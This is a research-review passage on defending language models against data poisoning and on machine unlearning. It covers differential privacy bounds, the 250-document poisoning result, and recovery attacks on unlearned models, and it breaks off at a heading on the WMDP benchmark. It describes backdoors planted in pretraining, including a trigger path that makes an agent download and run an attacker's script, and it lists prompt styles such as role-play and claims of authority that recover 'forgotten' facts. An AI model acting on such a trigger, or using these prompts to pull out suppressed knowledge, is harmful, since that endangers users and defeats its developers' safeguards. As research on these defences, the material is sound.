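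Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this idea into a theorem. The privacy definition applies to any set of possible models, including those with the attacker's backdoor, so after one poisoned record is added, the probability of a backdoored model is at most e^ε times what it was without that record, plus δ. The result holds even if the attacker knows everything except the random noise, including the whole training set and the algorithm.

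### From one record to many

Most attackers will plant more than one record. To bound the effect of k records, imagine adding them one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets from D₀ (clean) to Dₖ. Applying the definition at each link gives

Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Dₖ₋₁) ∈ S] + δ

≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(Dₖ₋₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ

and after k links

Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

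This is called group privacy, and Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) state it in the same form in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. The limit grows exponentially with the number of poisoned records. Suppose a model trained on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of showing the behaviour the attacker wants, and δ is negligible. At ε = 2, one poisoned record can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million. Five can raise it to at most 2.2%, and with seven the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. At ε = 0.1, the attacker would need at least 132 records to reach a 50% chance.

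### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents an attacker needs to poison a language model. Earlier work assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. They ran each configuration three times, producing 72 models in total. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish whenever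 its input contained the trigger.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest one, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on whether they were mixed with 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

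For 250 documents at ε = 2 per document, kε is 500, and e^500 is about 10²¹⁷, so the guarantee sets no meaningful limit on the attack. VaultGemma, the privately trained Google model described earlier, has an even weaker guarantee against this attack because its ε of 2 applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill about 410 sequences. With VaultGemma's δ, the δ term alone exceeds 1 after 13 sequences. To guarantee that 250 documents could not raise the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to 50%, a developer would need an ε of about 0.05 per document. Private training at a much larger ε already set VaultGemma's capability back by several years.

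A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish is fairly harmless, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous backdoor would survive later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose. One document, written as a programmer's note on a routine fix, mentioned that a file path containing a certain company's name triggers a command to download and run a script, which the attacker controls.

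The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts containing such a path, compared with 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks. Poisoning 0.1% of this data takes 100 million tokens, far more than the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used, but some attacks on the largest model succeeded with only 0.0005% of the data poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens.

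### What private training does to real poison

The group privacy bound allows for the worst possible attack, and real attacks may do less damage. Ma and colleagues attacked simple differentially private models, and all their attacks did less damage than the bound permits. In one attack, poisoning 100 of 1,598 records made a model with ε = 1 more likely to rate a poor wine highly.

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. Poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, so DP-SGD's clipping step weakens them most. In a small classifier, clipping with a little noise cut the success rate of single-example attacks from 46.6% to 9.0%. Attackers who could use several examples still succeeded at least 94% of the time, but under the strictest useful clipping they needed 5.4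 poisoned examples on average instead of 1.1. Heavy noise cut their success rate to 7%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

Results for DP-SGD are more encouraging on a larger model. *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for studying how defences interact, reports a test on a three-billion-parameter model with 67 poisoned records.

| Training | Attack success | Accuracy lost |
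|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 98.9% | – |
| ε = 8 | 3.6% | up to 2.0 points |
| ε = 1 | 2.0% | up to 7.6 points |

At ε = 8, the exponent in the group bound is 536, so the theorem cannot explain this protection, which must come from how clipping and noise affected this particular attack. *Amulet* warns that the protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows and that the result may not hold for other models and attacks.

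An attacker who knows about the clipping can also plan for it. Jagielski and colleagues found that standard backdoor attacks on image classifiers had little effect once gradients were clipped. They designed poison that pushes the model in the direction where its parameters normally vary least, so that even a small push stands out. This let them demonstrate about ten times as much leakage as before. Tests that use only standard attacks therefore probably overstate the protection.

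The gap between proven and measured privacy loss can also shrink if an attacker chooses the model's starting parameters. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, started training from deliberately unfavourable parameters and measured an ε of up to 7.21 against a proven limit of 10. This matters for organisations that use differential privacy to fine-tune a model downloaded from a stranger.

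Some attackers poison training data to steal other people's records. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) planted forms that resembled the victim's but contained wrong numbers, and designed them so that training made those numbers less likely. The true number then stood out, and the model memorised it. By poisoning data alone, they extracted up to 86% of the secrets from language models. DP-SGD stopped the models from producing the secrets, but Al Mamun and colleagues could still recover them by trying candidate numbers and comparing the model's error on each with its error on close variants.

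This does not contradict the privacy theorem, which holds whatever else is in the training data. If a secret is one of a billion equally likely numbers and appears in only one record, an attacker has at most about a three-in-a-million chance of guessing it from a model trained with ε = 8 and negligible δ. Recovering such a secret reliably would take a much larger ε, several copies of the secret in the training data, or a short list of candidates.

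Private training also depends on the training code being trustworthy, because malicious code could switch DP-SGD off. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* describes a 2026 attack in which malicious code supplied with a model makes it memorise secrets during fine-tuning. DP-SGD at ε = 4 reduced the attack's success to zero, but also removed over half of what the model gained from fine-tuning on tasks where it had to learn something new.

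### Certified robustness

Some researchers try to prove that an attacker working within certain limits could not change a given prediction. One method is to train many differentially private models on the same data, each with fresh random noise, and let them vote. Suppose 1% of them answer a question wrongly. With k poisoned records, the share of wrong answers can rise to at most e^(kε) × 1%, ignoring δ, and the majority answer stays correct while this is below 50%. The vote is therefore certified against up to 39 poisoned records at ε = 0.1, but only one at ε = 2.

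*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) improves on this calculation by working out directly how distinguishable the results of training become when k records change, rather than multiplying a single-record bound k times. The method also adds noise to the input when the model is used, because a backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the later input. It requires training many models. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small images.

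A related technique splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on the answer. A poisoned record can then change only one vote. The winning answer is safe against 250 poisoned documents only if it leads by more than 500 votes. That requires more than 500 models, each trained on a small fraction of the data, which is impractical for large language models.

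Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) use neither voting nor noise in *Abstract Gradient Training*. They treat poisoning, unlearning and privacy as versions of one question: how far could the trained parameters move if somebody changed up to n records? The change is adding or altering records for poisoning, removing them for unlearning, and swapping one for privacy.

The method tracks the lowest and highest possible values of every parameter throughout training. It limits each number in each example's gradient to between −κ and κ, so replacing n examples in a batch of b directly changes each number in the average gradient by at most 2nκ/b. With κ = 0.1, replacing ten examples in a batch of 1,000 changes each number by at most 0.002. The ranges then widen from step to step, because uncertain parameters produce uncertain gradients. If every model within the final ranges gives the same answer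 to a question, that answer is certified.

This typically adds less than twice the running time of ordinary training, but the ranges can become too wide to prove anything. The calculation assumes the worst case for each parameter separately, even though no single set of poisoned records could cause them all at once. Useful guarantees often need large batches or few passes through the data. The bounds are also loose for multi-class cross-entropy, the measure of error that language models normally train on. An exact version of the calculation exists, but its computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

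### Knowledge that many documents share

Differential privacy was designed to let researchers learn about a population without learning about individuals. In the standard example, a medical study may reveal that smoking causes cancer but not whether a particular smoker took part. A language model trained with differential privacy should likewise learn information that appears in thousands of documents, including some that is dangerous.

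If 5,000 papers and forum posts describe parts of a method for making a toxin, removing any one of them would hardly change what the model learns. The privacy guarantee therefore allows the model to learn the method. DP-SGD's noise does not prevent this either, because it mostly hides rare facts and leaves repeated ones learnable.

A developer could add enough noise to hide anything that appears in fewer than 5,000 documents. But this would also remove equally rare harmless knowledge, including much of medicine and engineering, because DP-SGD doesn't distinguish documents by their meaning. Private training can help when a dangerous detail appears in only one document, such as a leaked laboratory protocol. Even then, the model may infer the missing detail from general knowledge of chemistry. Somebody has to identify a dangerous subject to remove it, for example by filtering the training text.

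### Refusals and other safety behaviour

No published study seems to have measured whether private training changes how often a model refuses harmful requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. DP-SGD might reduce this damage by limiting how much each new example can change the model, or worsen it by adding noise that disturbs the parameters refusals depend on.

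Applying DP-SGD to the safety training itself looks riskier. If only a few examples teach the model to refuse an unusual kind of request, the noise could hide them as it hides rare facts. Ramesh and colleagues found that models made more false statements after private fine-tuning. This is the closest evidence, but it does not show what happens to refusals.

### Federated learning

Sometimes the people who own the data do not want to hand it over at all. In federated learning, the data stays on their phones or in their hospitals, and a central server coordinates the training:

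1. The server sends the current model to a group of participants, called clients.
2. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data.
3. Each client sends back its changed parameters, or just the changes, called an update.
4. The server averages the results, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and starts the next round.

Training data can leak even when its owners keep it and share only model updates. *SafeLM* (2026) cites earlier research that reconstructed training examples from the updates alone. To address this risk, Bonawitz and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, designed a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

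Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have updates of 3, 5 and 2. Ana and Ben share the number 7, Ana and Cara share 4, and Ben and Cara share 9. Ana sends 3 + 7 + 4 = 14, Ben sends 5 − 7 + 9 = 7, and Cara sends 2 − 4 − 9 = −11. The server adds these and gets 10, the correct sum, because the secret numbers cancel out. In the real protocol, each update is a long list of numbers and the arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so each message looks random.

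If Cara's phone loses its connection, her secret numbers no longer cancel. Each client therefore splits the key to its secret numbers into pieces beforehand and gives one to every other client. Any large enough group can rebuild the key, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. After Cara drops out, the others help the server rebuild her key and remove the leftover numbers.

A dishonest server could exploit this by pretending that Cara had dropped out, obtaining her key and unmasking a message she had sent. Each client therefore adds a second random number and splits that into pieces too. The other clients reveal the pieces of the key if a client dropped out, or the pieces of the second number if it finished, but never both for the same client. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that, with about a thousand clients and a million parameters, the protocol sends 1.73 times as much data as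 unprotected updates would.

### Poison in an update nobody can read

Secure aggregation also hides poisoned updates. If Cara sends an update of 200 instead of 2, the server receives a sum of 208 and cannot tell whose update inflated it. Many defences for federated learning compare the clients' updates and discard the unusual ones, but the server cannot do this when it receives only the total. Testing the finished model may not help either, since Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents passed ordinary tests. In Al Mamun and colleagues' federated experiments, one malicious client was enough to recover up to 100% of the targeted secrets held by honest clients.

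One defence is to limit the length of every update, which is called clipping. Without a limit, an attacker among 1,000 equally weighted clients can multiply its update by 1,000 to cancel out the averaging. A limit of 1 ensures that it can move the average by at most 0.001 per round. Clipping also shrinks the updates of honest clients with unusual data, and it does not stop an attacker who stays within the limit for many rounds. *SafeLM* describes it as only a partial defence against backdoors.

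The server also has to verify that clients keep their updates within the limit, but it cannot measure an update that it cannot read. Clients can attach a zero-knowledge proof that their hidden update is short enough. This requires extra computation and communication from every client in every round, and the overhead grows with the number of parameters, which makes it difficult for phones to handle. The proof also doesn't check the update's direction, so the server would still accept a poisoned update of permitted size.

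Client-level differential privacy helps more than document-level differential privacy. It treats everything a client contributes as one record, so if one client submits 250 poisoned documents, the exponent at ε = 2 is 2 instead of 500. An attacker who can register 250 fake clients raises the exponent back to 500. This defence therefore depends on checking who the clients are, which may require them to give up some privacy.

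None of these limits on clients stops a malicious server. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a server that reconstructs training data from clients' updates and uses it to plant a backdoor. Secure aggregation combined with light noise did not prevent the attack, although the noise made the reconstructions less accurate. The noise was too weak to count as a practical differential privacy defence, so the experiment does not show how well such a defence would work.

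A compromise is to run secure aggregation in small groups. With 1,000 clients in groups of ten, the server sees 100 sums and can discard any that look suspicious. But discarding a sum also discards the updates of up to nine honest clients, and each client's update is hidden among only ten instead of a thousand.

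## Deleting specific training data from a trained model

A developer has to choose differential privacy before training starts. Requests to delete data come later, sometimes years after release, and retraining a large model for each request would be extremely expensive. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result more cheaply by changing the finished model. Much of the demand for it comes from European law.

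### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have organisations erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when the organisation used the data unlawfully or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. There are exceptions for purposes such as freedom of expression. Deleting somebody's record from a dataset is easy, but whether the organisation must also change a model it trained on that record depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

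In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected the view that a trained model is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" risk, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

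The answer therefore depends on what access the attacker has. Output filters alone may not be enough, because the EDPB also wants regulators to consider direct access to the model. An open-weight model that can reproduce its training data would have trouble passing the EDPB's test.

The GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model, but the developer has to show that the model is anonymous. If a developer used personal data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase that part of the dataset. If that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB mentions retraining as a possible remedy. It also lists unlearning among the extra safeguards a company might offer, but cautiously describes it as techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data".

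The GDPR may soon change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed on a position on amending it. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many companies already do this, but its legality is disputed. The privacy group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026).

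The change would make it harder to demand erasure on the grounds that the training was unlawful. People could still object to the use of their data, and a successful objection is also a ground for erasure. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data. That would leave open the question of whether a model contains personal data. The change is not yet law. Cornelißen, citing Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and the two institutions must then negotiate.

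### Exact and certified unlearning

Researchers call the data to be removed the forget set and the rest the retain set. The ideal result is the model the developer would have had without the forget set. Training is random, however, so two runs on identical data produce different weights, and the definition has to compare probabilities. Let A be the training procedure, D the full dataset, F the forget set and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

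Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S]

Retraining from scratch on the retain set satisfies this automatically. Certified unlearning allows a small difference, which it measures with the same ε and δ as differential privacy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization*, give the definition as a pair of inequalities:

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S] + δ

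Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] + δ

If a developer trained the model with differential privacy, both inequalities already hold for any single record, and U does not need to change the model. In exchange, the model is less capable from the start. The guarantee weakens as more records are deleted at once, at the same rate as it does when more records are poisoned.

For simple models, there is a way to get a certificate that takes less computation. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, its estimate of an average, and training minimises half the sum of squared errors on the records 2, 4 and 9, which gives θ = 5. To remove the 9, we calculate the slope of that record's error at θ = 5, which is 5 − 9 = −4, divide it by the curvature of the remaining records' error, which is 2, and add the result to θ. The new value is 5 − 2 = 3, the average of 2 and 4, which is the same value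 that retraining would give.

This is a Newton step. It is exact here because the error is a perfect parabola. For other models whose error has a single valley, it gets close to the right answer, and the developer adds enough noise to hide the remaining difference. A neural network's error has no such simple shape, and a table of curvatures for a billion parameters would have 10¹⁸ entries. Zhang and colleagues describe fine-tuning the network on the retain set with added noise instead, but this brings back the accuracy loss of private training.

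Even exact unlearning can leave a fact in the model if other training data contains it. If somebody's address appears on five websites and the developer deletes one of them from the training data, a model retrained from scratch on the rest may still reproduce the address. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that a model that seems to have lost a fact can often infer it from related facts that remain. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025) examines such mismatches between technical methods and policymakers' aims.

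### SISA: planning for deletion

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the cost of exact unlearning by organising the training differently from the start. They called the method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Divide the data at random into separate parts, called shards.
2. Train one model on each shard, without any exchange of information between them.
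3. Divide each shard into slices. Train on the first slice and save a copy of the model, then train on the first two slices and save another copy, and so on until the model has learned from the whole shard.
4. To answer a question, ask all the models and combine their answers, for instance by a vote.
5. To delete a record, find its shard and slice, go back to the copy saved just before training on that slice, remove the record, and repeat the training from there.

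The result is exact because the record never affected the other models or the earlier copies.

With ten shards, deleting one record means retraining at most a tenth of the system. Slicing only slightly reduces this, because nearly every deletion requires repeating the late stages of training, which cover the most data. If every stage makes the same number of passes over its data, ten slices save an average of 30% of the work within a shard, so one deletion takes about 7% of the computation of full training. Adding more slices can't raise the average saving within a shard above a third.

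The savings shrink quickly when there are several deletions. If k records are scattered at random over S shards, the average number of shards that contain at least one of them is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

For ten shards and 20 records, the expected number of shards to retrain is 10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 8.8, so the developer has to retrain almost everything. Handling the 20 requests one by one would be worse. Without slicing, it would mean retraining a shard 20 times, which takes as much computation as two complete training runs. Saving up requests to process together takes less computation, but Article 17 requires erasure without undue delay.

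A single person's request could easily require this many deletions, since it might cover 20 web pages that mention them. The developer could put all of a person's pages in one shard if it knew whom each page was about, but it seldom knows this for web text.

With 1,000 shards, 20 deletions would require redoing about 2% of the training, but each model would learn from only a thousandth of the data, and language models need a great deal of data to work well. Even with ten shards, the developer has to run ten models to answer every question. Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on classifiers, mostly of images, where small models and voting work reasonably well. SISA also can't help a developer who has already trained a model in the ordinary way.

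### Approximate methods for language models

Most unlearning research on language models therefore starts from a finished model and adjusts its weights, with no guarantee about how close the result comes to retraining. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse to make the forget set less likely. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, write the quantity to minimise as

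L = average of log π(y | x) over the forget set

where π(y | x) is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x. The trouble is that a logarithm has no lower limit. Gradient ascent goes on pushing just as hard after the answer has become hopelessly unlikely, and it eventually ruins the rest of the model.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) fixes this by borrowing from the methods that train chat models on people's preferences. It treats each answer in the forget set as one that somebody rejected:

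L = average of −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))

Here π_ref is the model before unlearning, β is a setting the developer chooses, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. With β = 1 and r = π/π_ref, the formula reduces to 2 · log(1 + r), and it pushes down the answer's log-probability 2r/(1 + r) times as hard as gradient ascent does. At the start r = 1, so the two methods push equally hard. Once the answer is one-ninth as likely as before, NPO pushes only 0.2 times as hard as gradient ascent, and at one ninety-ninth the figure is 0.02, so NPO nearly stops by itself once the answer has become very unlikely.

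A variant called SimNPO drops π_ref from the formula, so the developer doesn't have to run a second copy of the model. Another, AltPO, also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, because a model trained only to avoid certain answers may produce nonsense. Developers often add ordinary training on the retain set to protect the model's other abilities.

Unlearning can still cause damage that standard benchmarks miss. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found harmless questions that the original models could answer but the unlearned ones could not. In the worst case, an unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of the test questions.

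### How TOFU and MUSE score forgetting

To measure unlearning properly, researchers need to compare the model with one retrained without the deleted data. Retraining a commercial model for this purpose is impractical, so Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a small artificial test called *TOFU*. It consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. The researcher fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 answers and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere. The researcher can also make the ideal comparison model with little compute, by fine-tuning on only the remaining authors.

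TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with this ideal one. For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU measures the probability each model gives to several wrong answers relative to the right one. A statistical test then compares the two models' results, and forget quality is the test's p-value. A score near 1 means the test found almost no difference, and a score below 0.05 means the difference is probably real. A second score, model utility, measures performance on questions about the other invented authors, real authors and general knowledge.

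A high forget quality is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks. The smallest version of the test uses only 40 questions, so a comparison can pass with a p-value of about 0.16 even if 40% of one model's results fall below some level and 65% of the other's do. The score also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to prepared answers, so it does not directly measure what the model writes when asked a question.

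*MUSE*, by Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), tests unlearning methods on real text from news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks separately whether the model can still recite the deleted text, whether it can still answer questions about it, and whether membership inference reveals that the text was in the training data. It also measures how much unlearning damages the model's other abilities and whether the method still works with larger forget sets and repeated requests.

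The membership score compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, and the ideal result is zero. A deviation in either direction indicates that the deleted text was in the training data. The model may still assign the text an unusually high probability, or it may assign an unusually low one, which indicates that someone tried to remove it.

Both benchmarks use fixed questions. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that a real attacker who knows how the developer did the unlearning can adapt the questions to look for what remains.

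### Why the order of training matters

Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO are local methods, meaning that they calculate gradients only on the forget set. This takes little compute, but Yu and colleagues showed that it also prevents these methods from matching retraining in general, because the right adjustment depends on how the model reached its current state.

A one-parameter model is enough to see why. Suppose it predicts θ, and the forget set is a single record with the value y. Gradient ascent on the squared error (θ − y)² with step size η changes the parameter to

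θ + 2η(θ − y)

Two models that learn from the same data in different orders can end up with slightly different parameters. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels y and shows that the difference between the models grows by a factor of 1 + 2η at every step. With η = 0.05 the factor is 1.1, so the difference is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Once the models are far enough apart, they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

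Yu and colleagues proved this for linear models with many parameters, trained in two stages. A retrained model would also depend on the order of training, so each unlearned model may need its own target. Even then, at least one unlearned model must eventually fail to match its target, because the distance between the two targets is fixed while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing. A stronger objection is that gradient ascent ruins any model if it goes on long enough, and sensible developers stop early. The theorem does not establish what happens in the first few steps.

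Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on instruction following, the TOFU dataset of fictitious author profiles, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, with the refusal training first, second, third or last, and then used the same local methods to unlearn the refusals. The versions diverged within a few unlearning steps. In the larger models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores differed by over 20% depending on the training order.

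Forgetting was nearly always slowest when refusal training came last. With gradient ascent on the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when refusal training came first, but by only 2.9 when it came last.

The training order also affected whether unlearning extended beyond the targeted text. In another experiment, a three-billion-parameter model learned two differently worded answers to each of 40 unsafe requests, as well as a refusal, in six different orders. The researchers then unlearned one of the two wordings. In four of the six cases, only that wording became less likely, while in the other two, both did. A developer who tests only the exact text it removed could therefore wrongly conclude that the model no longer gives the unsafe answer, and whether this happens depends on more than the algorithm.

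These experiments measured how far the models moved apart, and did not compare them with retrained ones. The result also does not cover methods that use the retain set, methods such as SISA that prepare for deletion during training, or certified methods. A developer with a full training record could in principle take the training order into account, but someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has no such record.

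### Verifying a deletion

Suppose a company says it has deleted your data from its model and gives a regulator the new weights. The regulator cannot confirm the claim from the weights alone, because exact unlearning is defined by the probabilities of all the models a procedure might produce, and the regulator has only one of those models.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with a record and training without it can produce the same weights. Each training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. If your record has a gradient of 2 and the other two records in the batch have gradients of 1 and 3, the average is 2 with or without your record. A company might therefore be able to construct a training log that omits your record but leads to practically the same model. It could then claim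 to have unlearned the record without changing the model.

Real gradients have millions of dimensions, and matching them exactly is much harder. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta and colleagues examined models saved partway through training and proved that no other batch could have produced exactly the same results at those points. Small mismatches also grew into visible differences by the end of training. A regulator who insists on exact reproduction could therefore catch many forged logs, but this requires saved models and logs from the training run, so the finished weights are still not enough.

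Testing a model can sometimes show that a deletion failed. If the model still recites a long random number that appeared only in one person's record, the company has not removed that record from the model. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the deletion worked, because extraction and membership inference attacks often fail on data known to be in the training set. To confirm a deletion, a regulator needs evidence about the process, such as a signed statement from protected hardware or a zero-knowledge proof that the company ran a particular training program on a dataset without the record.

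### Getting the deleted facts back

In practice, most researchers ask the more modest question of whether anyone can recover the deleted information. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026), by a team from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested this for six unlearning methods on TOFU, using only the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Microsoft Research presented the results in November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

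Two of the methods relied on special prompts and left the weights unchanged. Their forget quality was poor from the start and fell almost to zero as the number of authors to forget grew, so the team attacked only the four methods that changed the weights. These were NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, discussed earlier, and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal response to text from the forget set.

The attacks used all 40 questions about two forgotten authors. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles, such as role-play, a claim of authority or a sentence to complete, and tried again if an attempt failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

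| Method | Forget quality (1 is best) | Membership score (0 is best) | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 29.43 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 4.28 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | −5.41 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | −29.93 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

By this measure, unlearning had hardly made the facts harder to obtain. SimNPO's forget quality was the best possible to two decimal places, yet the attack recovered three quarters of the answers. Even the simple "direct" style, which told the model to answer from its training data and give the full facts, recovered between 77.5% and 82.5%. Multiple-choice questions were the least effective, at 45% to 70%. The membership score had already shown some signs of a problem with NPO and RMU, but not with the other two methods.

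The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall finding. A person checked ten of the judge's decisions and agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a recovery. One model described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored this answer 0.739.

There is also no figure for a model that never learned about the two authors, which would still get some answers right by guessing. For example, it could guess from Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's name that he was born in Kuwait City, or guess whether he is a man or a woman. Without this comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 72.8% is guesswork, a problem that also affects claims about memorisation. But guessing cannot explain everything, because the models' correct answers also include Al-Kuwaiti's Prix Goncourt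 win and a long sentence about another author's parents, reproduced word for word.

Plain questions in seven other languages recovered only 2.95% of the answers, and none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. These figures use a different measure, which counts overlapping words and so may miss correct answers in other languages.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) raises a wider objection to recovery tests. A test can itself put information into the model, which researchers may mistake for knowledge it already had. The risk is greatest when the test involves further training. Deeb and Roger designed their experiment in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) to avoid this problem. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on some of the removed facts, then asked it about others that it could not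 infer from the first group. If the model gets these right, it must still have known them.

This brought back at least 88% of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy on facts learned in their original training. Deeb and Roger also found that testing on facts added later by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, can make an unlearning method look more robust than it is. TOFU may therefore be an easier test than deleting something a model learned from the web.

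Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that many unlearning methods mainly break the connection between a model's internal features and its final layer, which produces the answer. The features still clearly distinguish the "forgotten" data. A small amount of further training may therefore be enough to repair the connection, and anyone who has the model's weights can do that training. Zhang and colleagues searched an image classifier for deleted knowledge by slightly changing its parameters. For two of the three approximate methods they tested, including gradient ascent, the results differed markedly from those for a model retrained without the data.

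## Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model

A company asked to delete someone's data at least knows which records to look for. A developer that wants to keep its model from helping someone make a biological weapon has no list of documents to remove, because the relevant knowledge is scattered across many documents, most of them harmless on their own. The developer cares about what someone could do with the model's help, regardless of which documents the model learned from.

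Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, rank what a model might unlearn by how hard it is to remove. The effect of particular training documents is the easiest to remove. General knowledge that many documents share is harder, and knowledge with both dangerous and beneficial uses is harder still. Abilities that emerge when a model combines several kinds of knowledge and skill are the hardest, because nobody can trace them to a particular set of documents.

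Researchers also judge success differently here, by testing whether the model can still answer questions on the dangerous subject. They can't compare it with a retrained model, because nobody can say exactly which documents to leave out of training to produce a model without bioweapons knowledge. They still use a forget set, but it is only a sample, and the unlearning has to extend to dangerous facts that the sample doesn't contain.

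### The WMDP benchmark

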